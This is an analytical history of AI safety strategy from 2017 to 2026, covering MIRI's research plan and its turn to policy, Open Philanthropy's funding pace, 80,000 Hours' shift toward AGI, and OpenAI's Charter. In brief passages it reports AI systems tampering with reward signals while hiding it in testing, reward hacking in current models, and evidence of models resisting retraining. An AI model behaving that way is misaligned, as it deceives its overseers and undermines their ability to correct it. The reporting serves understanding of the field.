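In its December fundraiser, MIRI (2017) set out how the research was supposed to lead to a good future. The staff had worked backward from that future, asking at each point what would most likely have brought it about. In the order in which they would happen, the steps were:

1. Research makes clear which approaches to AGI are relatively easy to understand and align.
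2. Leading developers deliberately steer toward those approaches.
3. One project with strong security and a commitment to the common good gets far enough ahead to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. Its developers can explain what each part of their system is doing.
4. That project builds an aligned AGI with the bare minimum of capabilities.
5. The AGI carries out a small set of scientific and engineering tasks, and the technology that results ends the period of acute danger.
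6. Humanity uses the stable period that follows to work out, without time pressure, what long-term future it wants.

MIRI's own research focused on the beginning of this chain. Its staff acknowledged that no existing project met all the conditions in step 3, and they called the chain only the most likely route to success.

Under MIRI's plan, developers needed the theory before AGI, when they were choosing how to build it, because MIRI did not expect that most approaches could be aligned afterward without delays of several years. In hindsight, developers were already choosing, since the transformer had come out six months earlier. If AGI comes from that line of work, developers needed the theory by the end of the 2010s, even if AGI itself takes until 2040.

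### Shorter timelines in 2017

In the April 2017 update, MIRI's staff cited AlphaGo as one reason for their shorter timelines. It impressed them because existing techniques, given enough computing power, had run into surprisingly few obstacles and had not needed a big new idea. This suggested that AI would need fewer breakthroughs to reach human ability in other areas too. MIRI also pointed to the money and talent coming into the field, the signs that AGI research could be profitable, and the number of top groups openly aiming for AGI.

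MIRI's researchers disagreed about when AGI would arrive, but on average they thought arrival before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. Their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035. That October, MIRI quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that people would probably remain about as ignorant of the date "until very near the end", so anyone waiting for an unmistakable signal would act too late.

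In the same update, Soares scored the progress of each research area on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Each score reflects the largest technical result of the year. The figures in parentheses are his earlier predictions.

| Area | Question | 2015 | 2016 | Prediction for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | How can a reasoner handle unproved mathematics, and a world that contains the reasoner? | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 |
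| Decision theory | What counts as a good choice for an agent inside the world? | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor smarter than itself? | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 1 |
| Error tolerance | How can people correct a system that has flaws? | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 1 |
| Value specification | How can people give a system the goals they intend? | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 |

The high scores went to the theory of reasoning. Progress was slowest on error tolerance and value specification, which are closest to the practical problem of controlling an AI, and Soares had been too optimistic about both. The scores measured only one year's progress. MIRI did not publish an estimate of how much work was left, which a plan with a deadline needs. The predictions for 2017 were low partly because MIRI was moving researchers' time into new projects that it did not intend to publish.

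Those projects were exploratory, and MIRI planned to keep them private at least through late 2017, partly to avoid helping others build AGI and partly so that researchers wouldn't have to weigh the danger of every new idea. MIRI also concentrated its outreach on the organizations already in the lead, because if AGI was coming soon, new developers would have less time to appear and the existing ones would matter more. MIRI was working on a research project with DeepMind and was on good terms with OpenAI.

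MIRI's response to shorter timelines was thus to do more research, and faster. It planned to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million in 2017, up from $1.75 million the year before, but spent about $1.9 million because more researchers left than it had expected. The December fundraiser brought in $2.5 million from 358 donors, and MIRI set out to hire about ten more research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. It expected to spend $3.5 million in 2019 but spent more than $5.4 million.

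### New research directions and a policy of not publishing

In November 2018 Soares described in general terms what the new staff would work on. They would mainly look for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by adjusting their parameters in small steps to reduce their errors. MIRI wanted a method that was just as widely applicable but produced systems whose workings people could understand. Its researchers would write software to test their ideas, often in the programming language Haskell. Agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician, but good engineers could contribute to this work, so MIRI could now more easily use money to expand its research.

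Soares wrote that "haste is essential", but the project was slow. In April 2017 the staff had reasoned that if AGI came early, it would probably resemble existing machine learning. Eighteen months later, their most ambitious project aimed to replace the foundations of machine learning. Soares argued that an AGI built on principles like those of 2018 would be too opaque to align, even after major progress on making such systems reliable. If he was right, a replacement was necessary no matter how long it took. But developers would have to adopt it in time, so the project would be least useful in the early scenarios that MIRI had just decided to take more seriously.

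The announcement also introduced a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Soares thought researchers would make more progress if they didn't have to write for outsiders, who would gain little from half-finished ideas. Researchers had also reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where they could develop an idea before worrying about its dangers.

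Soares explained those dangers with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that tracks rounding errors, makes results more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster. If MIRI's ideas were like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can sort pictures of cats, though it can't do so on its own. He didn't think anyone could tell in advance which of the two a new theory of alignment would resemble.

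The danger was greater if AGI was far away, because a new theory would have little time to influence how others built AGI if deep learning was already close to it. Many at MIRI considered it plausible that deep learning was that close, and the organization was increasingly worried about AGI arriving early. But Soares would not commit to a course that was safe only if timelines were short, so the policy was in effect a hedge against AGI arriving late.

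Soares expected the policy to make it substantially harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get useful criticism from outside and show donors what they were paying for. The policy has also made the project hard to assess, because almost nobody except the people who ran it has seen the work.

### The failure of the 2017 push

Soares had written in 2018 that nobody involved expected the new research "to die soon". A year later MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* quoted Soares's judgment that the research had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed.

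MIRI was losing hope in the theory partly because the work was moving too slowly. Soares argued that alignment research has a deadline, so a project that is too slow should give way to one that might finish in time, even if the slow project could eventually succeed. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, but trying to rescue it took time away from the search for something better.

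MIRI had no replacement ready. It considered hosting a variety of research approaches, committing to a new one, or carrying over parts of the old. Some staff left, and others tried to save what they could of the old work. MIRI's leaders had not become more hopeful about other groups' methods and did not expect their next direction to resemble what was popular elsewhere.

The search lasted through 2021 and 2022. MIRI supported agent foundations research on a small scale, without trying to expand the team. Its senior researchers debated with people at other organizations and wrote up views they had never properly explained. Late in 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". MIRI's spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022.

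### The turn to policy

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, as part of a wider move toward public advocacy among AI safety organizations, and announced the change in January 2024. Bourgon, who had become chief executive the previous autumn, listed policy, communications and research as its objectives, with research likely to have the lowest priority. The policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it from reckless actors.

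Yudkowsky had argued in *TIME* magazine in March 2023 that the minimum necessary step was an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with real enforcement. In case governments would not go that far, MIRI proposed that they build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. Bourgon thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to work.

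Bourgon gave these reasons for the change:

- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of the staff had expected. They made it more plausible that developers could reach dangerous AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms.
- The public and policymakers were more receptive to warnings about extinction than MIRI had expected.
- Prominent AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had spoken out, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority.

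According to a footnote, a poll in the fall of 2023 asked most MIRI researchers how many years away AGI was, as defined by a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years, and one answer of 52 raised the mean to 14.6.

The announcement also included a dissent from Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research. She agreed that a push for regulation could help in the short term but thought MIRI had more to offer through research over the medium to long term. She wanted more experimental work, along with technical arguments for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. She expected this to achieve more than philosophical arguments for the public, and she did not count on much regulatory success within one to three years.

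In April 2024 MIRI announced a technical governance team, which was part of what Thiergart wanted. The team began with her and Peter Barnett and planned to grow to five to eight people. Harlan Stewart wrote in MIRI's newsletter that month that the team would look for weaknesses in existing safety proposals, design technical parts of regulation and advise policymakers. Within a few months the team had sent comments to the US standards agency NIST and to four senators who had proposed a framework for AI risks.

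The original theory team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that AI capabilities had advanced rapidly, and that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. The leadership considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, before deciding to part ways. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the decision process and then on looking for grants and jobs. He set up a page where readers could fund his research directly.

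By December 2024 MIRI held that alignment research, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes this case to general readers. Going into 2026, MIRI based its fundraising appeal on the book and its governance team. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one employee called the book and the early agent foundations work "slam dunks". The employee also said that an ambitious research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing.

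### How far timelines explain the change

MIRI cited a lack of time when it gave up its main research project in 2020 and again when its theory team left in 2024. These explanations deserve weight because MIRI gave them at the time, but when it shortened its timelines in 2017, it expanded its research. Its response changed because in 2017 the staff believed they had promising work to speed up, and by the end of 2020 they no longer did.

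The forecasts may not have changed much. By the fall of 2023, the median researcher expected AGI in 9 years, or around 2032. If the median forecast in 2017 was 2035, which was then 18 years away, the expected wait had shrunk by nine years, six because time had passed and three because researchers had changed their minds. The staff did not publish a median in 2017, and it may have been later than 2035, in which case they changed their minds by more. A research program that needs fifteen years can run out of time as the years pass, even if its forecast was accurate from the start.

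The timing also suggests that language models were not the original cause. MIRI began scaling back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, about two years before ChatGPT. GPT-3 had come out in May 2020, but Soares did not mention it when he explained the failure. Money was not the obstacle, since Open Philanthropy alone gave MIRI $4.38 million that year. The pandemic probably wasn't the cause either, because many of the researchers who moved to the countryside together found that their work went faster.

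Language models had more influence on what MIRI chose next. Bourgon wrote that until recently MIRI put much more hope in a technical solution, because an international agreement would so obviously be difficult to get and enforce. The public reaction to ChatGPT made an agreement look less hopeless at a time when MIRI was losing hope in a technical solution. Without that reaction, MIRI might well have kept searching for a research plan.

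MIRI's leaders had also come to think that alignment was harder. By January 2024 Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at all at their current level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Someone who believes this would not go back to the 2017 plan even if AGI turned out to be thirty years away. Either the higher estimate of the difficulty or the sense that time was short could have been enough to end the plan.

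Critics have questioned how much MIRI changed its mind. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk Magazine*, objected that MIRI's central argument had stayed the same even though Yudkowsky once expected people to write AI by hand and deep learning works completely differently. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that the argument had never depended on the type of AI. He said Yudkowsky thought alignment would be hard even if builders understood every part of the machine, and that neural networks make it harder because nobody understands them that well.

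Sabien's reply reasonably defends the warning, but not the research plan. The 2017 chain of events required developers to choose a kind of AI that people could understand, but they chose neural networks trained by gradient descent. That choice would have broken the plan even if AGI were still decades away. If Bourgon was also right that developers might need few or no new ideas to reach AGI, theorists had little chance left to steer them toward a different design.

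### Whether MIRI gave up on theory too early

Several readers of the January 2024 announcement on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the AI safety community debates, thought MIRI was too pessimistic about solving alignment. One argued that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was out of reach. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein dropped that assumption. Progress of this kind can be invisible until it suddenly arrives. Another reader, who had argued with MIRI since 2011, thought it had once been overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly and was probably now overconfident about how hard the problem was.

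In response to the theory team's departure, a commenter on *MIRI updates* (2024) asked why an organization campaigning for a halt would not also support alignment research, the obvious use for the time a halt would provide. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, believing that theory should be ready for a time when AI could help with the research, but dropped it after talking to the team and concluding that its members would be better off in an organization that believed in their work.

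Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the organization still funded some alignment research and expected to support more. He said its leaders did not have enough hope for agent foundations in particular, though he thought it was good that the work existed. He added that MIRI remained open to projects that would be useful only if a halt happened.

MIRI's own record partly supports the objectors. Logical induction came quickly and surprised the people who had set the problem, as the ether example would suggest. But Soares had also rated the previous year's progress in that area as sizable, and there was no comparable result on correcting a flawed AI or giving it the right goals. MIRI ended 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, so it could have afforded to keep a small theory team as a hedge in case governments agreed to stop or AGI took longer than its staff expected.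 Its leaders decided against this because they doubted the work itself, and the researchers who still believed in it had to find their own funding.

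## Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours: from slow field-building to urgent spending

MIRI needed a finished theory before anyone built AGI. Open Philanthropy, which funded part of MIRI's research, had a less demanding plan. It wanted a field of capable people and institutions to exist by the time anyone knew what needed doing, and its staff assumed they could grow that field gradually. 80,000 Hours similarly assumed that people in the field would have time for long training before the world needed their work.

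### Karnofsky's case for patient funding

Holden Karnofsky was slow to take up AI safety. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled hearing MIRI's arguments in 2007. So few AI experts endorsed them that he spent years assuming the experts had good answers. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked in AI, he began to think that most experts had not engaged with the question. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and its warm reception did the most to change his mind. He hoped to recognize the next such cause faster.

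Karnofsky based his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years mainly on long technical discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They reviewed recent progress and tried to list the remaining obstacles. He warned that all three were his close friends and early in their careers, so they were not a representative sample. He gave less weight to a survey of leading researchers, whose median answer gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, because he suspected that most of them had answered without much thought.

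Karnofsky considered a twenty-year timeline urgent for a philanthropist because philanthropy had often taken very long to pay off, especially when its main contribution was to help organizations and fields grow. He thought one of the things philanthropy did best was to give groups steady, long-term support because of their leaders and mission, before they had immediate plans for impact.

His biggest reservation had been whether there was anything useful to fund. Transformative AI might use methods so different from those of 2016 that technical research done beforehand would be irrelevant. The 10% estimate weakened this objection, since the methods would have less time to change if AI came early. He had also learned of problems that seemed worth studying no matter when transformative AI arrived. One came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much reward as possible.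 A capable enough program might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports its reward and show no sign of this during testing.

That problem has persisted since 2016. Karnofsky's example was a program that played Atari games. The leading systems are now language models, but Berger and Oehlsen list "reward hacking" among the misbehaviors that current AI has shown. The research that Open Philanthropy funded on such problems is harder to defend, because its own leaders were later disappointed with the returns.

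Karnofsky had allowed for that. He mainly wanted more people with strong technical backgrounds thinking about AI risk, and he expected them to be valuable later even if their early work led nowhere. He also preferred grants that would help in many scenarios to grants that relied on a precise forecast. This protected the plan against surprises about the form AI would take, but less so against AI arriving early, because training people and growing organizations both take years.

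### The early grants

Karnofsky planned to fund the few groups already working on AI risk, academic research on technical problems, independent policy analysis, and fellowships to bring in new people. He saw few projects that were ready to fund, and he described senior staff time as scarcer than money. In the first months, his staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they didn't already know well and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected, although a few likely skeptics declined to talk.

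Open Philanthropy's staff were also unsure what would help. Berger and Oehlsen quote Luke Muehlhauser, who in 2020 could not say whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by favoring countries with lower safety standards. The organization therefore funded academic research, new institutions and training, and deliberately supported people who disagreed with one another. A funder that expected AGI within ten years might have made many of the same grants if it had been equally unsure what would help.

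The largest early grant did not fit this gradual approach. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI, or $10 million a year for three years, to start a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. The Berkeley center was receiving about $1.1 million a year. MIRI got $1.25 million a year from a three-year grant that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017).

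OpenAI's backers had already pledged $1 billion, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant could not change its finances much. Open Philanthropy stood to gain a say in how OpenAI handled safety. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, concluded that OpenAI stood to gain the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

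Comments in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the EA Forum, defend the grant against the charge that it helped create OpenAI. They say Sam Altman was inviting Open Philanthropy to join in and would not have minded a refusal. Karnofsky used his seat to make room for safety and governance concerns and to get other leaders to spend time on them, though it is hard to establish what difference any one director makes. None of this contradicts Hoffman, because if OpenAI did not need the money, the endorsement may well have been worth more to it.

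A board seat brings influence immediately, whereas doctoral students must first finish their training, so this grant would have been especially useful if OpenAI got close to transformative AI soon. By Hoffman's count, Open Philanthropy had put more than half of its AI safety money into this one grant, which looks much worse to critics after OpenAI's later conduct.

### Why Berger thought spending was too slow

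Eight years later, the field had grown faster than the funder's spending on technical research. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, chief executive Alexander Berger (2025) reported that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research projects in 2024. He judged this "too slow" and said the organization was now trying to catch up. Its technical team had also spent about $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents. If that money was part of the $50 million, only about half of the total went to other kinds of safety research.

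Berger blamed the slow pace on difficulty hiring qualified senior staff and on disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. He thought the disappointment had lasted too long because his colleagues were slow to recognize how AI progress was changing what such research could achieve. When AI systems were weak, researchers could do little more than speculate about an AI that would resist retraining. By 2024 they had suggestive evidence of such behavior in real models and could start testing countermeasures. Berger expected the returns on this research to keep growing over the next few years.

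Even a funder with a perfectly accurate AGI forecast could have made this mistake by judging technical research on its record from years when there was little to experiment on.

Open Philanthropy also had trouble hiring. Ajeya Cotra managed the technical grants until 2024, when she decided to concentrate on tracking AI capabilities and planning for transformative AI within a few years. Open Philanthropy looked for a senior outside replacement with extensive experience in technical safety but didn't find one, and Peter Favaloro took over the grants late that year. For years, no one had clear responsibility for information security, which includes protecting AI models from theft, even though staff had recognized its importance early.

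Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, explains the limits on funding differently. In the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he claimed that Dustin Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, which restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. In his account, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation because the staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The podcast's host called the episode "pretty one sided". Habryka's explanation fits controversial projects better than technical research, which seldom embarrasses a donor.

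Berger still thought the early field-building had been prescient. MATS, a research mentorship program that Open Philanthropy funds, was training more than 100 aspiring safety researchers a year. He thought Open Philanthropy's mistake was not expanding soon enough once there were more people and projects to support. In March 2025 he had a call for proposals open and planned to give out at least $40 million through it within a few months, but he had not decided whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster overall.

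### The scale-up of 2026

Emily Oehlsen took charge of the AI work the same month, and spending then rose very quickly. The figures in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* cover security and field-building as well as technical safety, so they are not comparable with Berger's $50 million.

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
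|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | More than $1 billion expected | More than $150 million so far |

Measured consistently, AI spending was set to grow about sixfold in two years, not the twentyfold suggested by comparing $1 billion with $50 million. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

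Shorter timelines were one of Coefficient Giving's reasons for spending more urgently. The head of its AI grantmaking wrote that her timelines had shortened because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write code, AI companies' growing revenue and her own daily use of AI. Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new donors and wants organizations to be large enough to use the new money well. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar they receive now is worth more than a dollar in two years.

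The expected influx of money is an important part of the explanation. Coefficient Giving is also giving significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare this year, which a belief that AGI is closer would not explain. Biosecurity spending has grown at least fivefold since 2024, nearly as fast as AI spending, though some of that growth may also reflect worries about AI helping people make biological weapons.

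Coefficient Giving has changed how it makes grants as well as how much it gives. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, set up an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It made most of its global catastrophic risk grants above $20 million in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization under Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous alignment research. That amount nearly equals the total for AI safety, security and field-building in 2024.

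Older grantees have grown too. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI is to get $68 million over three years, more than twice what it received in the previous four. Grants this large were possible partly because earlier, smaller ones had helped build teams that could use the money.

Coefficient Giving also tries to create organizations that it thinks should exist. Through Project Tailwind, which it launched with the 2026 announcement, it looks for people who could found ambitious AI safety organizations and gives them money to start. Its staff think many of these potential founders now work at leading AI companies.

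Claire Zabel launched a team in 2025 to work out what Coefficient Giving should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams specialize by subject and hedge across a range of possible arrival dates. The organization can therefore prepare seriously for an early arrival without everyone agreeing on a forecast. Its leaders think most of their work would be worthwhile even if transformative AI took much longer.

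Staff time is still the main limit on what Coefficient Giving can do, as it was for Karnofsky in 2016. The organization also sees more promising projects than people to work on them. The gradual approach produced a field, but after ten years it was still too small to use all the money available.

### Whether a 30-year median controlled the money

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Open Philanthropy's beliefs were the underlying problem. On 20 December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he asked for evidence against a criticism he had been making in private (Yudkowsky, 2025). He was criticizing Open Philanthropy and effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, particularly its members in Oxford. He believed they had expected AGI in about 30 years, had put the chance of AI ruining the world at 10% or less, and had let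 these views control funding and crowd out better ones.

He would accept as a rebuttal only cases from before ChatGPT in which people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the risk had directed substantial funding, or in which Open Philanthropy had publicly promoted their views. Its tolerance of internal dissent would not count, nor would its public statements that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared those statements to a distinguished passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will sink as early as next week, while others shout for everyone to reach the lifeboats.

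Yudkowsky's main evidence was Cotra's biological anchors report, which gave a median forecast of about 2050. He also recalled that most leaders who disagreed with it expected AI even later, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had told him in person that views like Cotra's would determine MIRI's chances of funding.

Some replies support his account of what people believed. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* drew longer replies on LessWrong, including one from the person who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI work between 2016 and 2022, evidently Karnofsky. In November 2021 he had publicly given transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, about a decade later than Cotra's median. A researcher whom Open Philanthropy had funded at the Berkeley center agreed that a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarized the organization's views around 2020.

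The respondents disagreed about whether those beliefs decided the grants. One of them, apparently Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, argued that staff had focused on early and dangerous scenarios because those were easier to influence. He thought most of the AI safety money had gone to preparing for AI that would arrive sooner and be more dangerous than Yudkowsky's figures implied. He pointed to Karnofsky's 2016 statement that AI would have been a lower priority without the 10% chance of an early arrival. If Shlegeris is the author, he is well informed but has a stake, since Redwood is a major grantee.

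Karnofsky recalled spending significant time considering what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%, and he accepts that his earlier timelines may have been bad. But he thinks following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse grants. Many of those people wanted more alignment research and less policy work, and some measured success partly by how much money was given out.

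A funder whose median forecast for transformative AI is far off can still have reason to prepare mainly for an early arrival. Suppose it gives transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, as Cotra did in 2020, and a dollar does ten times as much good if AI comes early, because so few other people are preparing for that. The early scenarios then contribute 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units of expected value per dollar and the later ones contribute 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so nearly two thirds of the expected value comes from scenarios the funder considers unlikely.

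The forecast still affects how fast to spend. If the chance of an early arrival rises to 50%, the same dollar is worth 5.5 units instead of 2.35, which is a strong reason to spend it now rather than save it. The respondents' argument therefore supports Open Philanthropy's choice of projects more than the amount it spent on them, which is what Berger himself criticized.

The charge against Oxford is the one the evidence contradicts most clearly. In 2017, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord ran an exercise in which FHI staff independently drew probability distributions for when AGI would arrive. Their eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, which put the group's median at 2034, 17 years away. These dates were recorded at the time, so they are more reliable than recollections. But FHI did not decide Open Philanthropy's grants. William MacAskill, another Oxford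 philosopher, recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally had shorter timelines than those in Cotra's report, though he called this a subjective impression.

Tom Davidson's feedback model, which gave earlier dates, also existed inside Open Philanthropy well before ChatGPT. Someone who helped build it wrote that the basic model and argument were in place by December 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* says the organization never had an institutional view on AI, and its staff did publish conflicting forecasts. Those forecasts show that the organization tolerated dissent, but Yudkowsky had already said that such tolerance would not persuade him.

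Outside forecasters often expected even slower progress. In 2020 Cotra's report forecast training runs costing $1 billion by 2025, whereas a group of superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Yudkowsky conceded that those forecasters might have been worse than Open Philanthropy, but he still thought admitting ignorance would have been better than publishing a median.

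He also suspected that researchers told the funder what it wanted to hear, and cited as an example an essay contest in which Open Philanthropy had given its prizes to entries arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. The former Berkeley researcher, by contrast, remembered someone at Open Philanthropy refusing to share an opinion with the center's researchers so that grantees wouldn't adapt to it, which the researcher had found frustrating.

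Most of this evidence comes from memory, and the grant files from before November 2022 would be better evidence. They could show when staff expected each grant to produce results, and whether staff rejected proposals for assuming that AI would arrive too soon. If most of the money went to work that could produce results by the mid-2030s, and few good proposals were rejected for that assumption, Yudkowsky is wrong about what controlled funding. A pattern of such rejections would support him, even if some projects that assumed early AI were funded. MIRI's $3.75 million grant in 2017, six months after it announced shorter timelines, counts slightly against him. It shows that people who expected AI early could get funding, but not that they influenced where the rest of the money went.

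### 80,000 Hours and long training

Before 2018, 80,000 Hours took a gradual approach to careers, encouraging young people to build skills, credentials and connections first and have an impact later. For technical AI safety, it usually recommended a doctorate in machine learning. This advice is sensible if the most important work is decades away, because researchers can finish their training and still have long careers when that work needs doing, but it becomes riskier as that time gets closer.

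80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so it already knew of the risk when it later changed its strategy. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours and Niel Bowerman, 2025) announced in March 2025 that the organization would put its proactive effort into helping people make the transition to AGI go well. Its staff considered AGI by 2030 plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They cited forecasts on Metaculus, Epoch AI's analysis of how far AI training could grow, and the views of people inside AI companies. Other members of the effective altruism movement had also pushed them to ask whether their plans matched their beliefs about timelines.

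Old articles on other subjects would stay online, but the organization would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It would recruit more actively for AI jobs and be more selective about other listings on its job board. It also suggested that readers consider work that produces results sooner, whatever cause they work on.

Many readers objected. The most popular reply came from a commenter, Rockwell, who thought the new direction was valuable but wanted a separate organization to pursue it. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building a trusted name in career advice for people with many concerns, and Rockwell argued that smaller groups could not quickly replace it. Rockwell added that short timelines make it more urgent for experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, even if they doubt the forecasts. Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours replied that such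 work still counted if it helped AI go better. He did not rule out a separate website, but he said the existing one failed to convey how urgent the staff thought AI was.

Another commenter, who works on AI full-time, doubted that shorter timelines had made the case for AI as an existential risk any stronger. About 30% of people in effective altruism say they would not have become involved without the movement's focus on the cause they care about most, so a narrower message could drive newcomers away. Noah Birnbaum, who organizes a student group at the University of Chicago, expected to stop referring new members to 80,000 Hours for advice. But Neel Nanda thought it far better for the organization to be open about where its advice led than to seem neutral.

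Chana Messinger, who had recently joined 80,000 Hours, supported the change but acknowledged that it might be "eating the seed corn". Some of the students who arrive with a general wish to do good later become AI safety researchers. Losing them would matter little if AGI came by 2030, but if it came in 2040, the field could be short of experienced people when it needed them. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the wider movement, offered to fill some of the gaps this left.

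A commenter called untanglerfish suggested that 80,000 Hours promise to return to its broader work if AI investment fell below a set amount or models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours had said its staff planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing, but it set no thresholds and warned that staff would need strong reasons to change course again.

80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) referred to "AGI by 2030" through January 2026 and now refers to AGI within the next decade. The staff think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though they give neither period more than a 50% chance. They kept the strategy, but the later date matters to someone deciding whether to start a doctorate. A student who began a six-year program in 2026 would graduate in 2032, too late if AGI came by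 2030 but possibly with a few useful years left if it came in 2035.

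## OpenAI and Anthropic: the plan to lead development safely

When AGI seemed closer, funders could spend faster and careers advisers could change their advice. OpenAI and Anthropic had less room to adjust because they planned to build AGI themselves. They assumed that a safety-minded developer could reach the front of the field and still be free to slow down when safety required it. Both companies reached the front, and by September 2026 their leaders were calling for the whole industry to slow down and looking to rivals and governments to make that possible.

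### From the launch statement to the Charter

In 2015, OpenAI's founders thought that without investors, they could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of the organization's own interests. The April 2018 Charter kept that aim but changed much of the approach.

| | Launch statement, December 2015 | Charter, April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A nonprofit with no financial obligations | Expects to need "substantial resources" |
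| Publication | Strongly encourages researchers to publish and will share any patents | Still publishes most research, but expects to publish less because of safety and security concerns |
| Position | Hopes to become a leading research institution | Must be at the cutting edge to have influence |
| Other developers | Will collaborate freely | Will stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and assist it |

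The wording of OpenAI's launch statement has also changed. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the statement on the day of the launch, including a promise to distribute AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website reads "as possible", without "safely".

The Charter's most unusual clause committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI's leaders worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The commitment would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Even a careful developer may feel pressure to skip tests unless it has a long enough lead to finish them.

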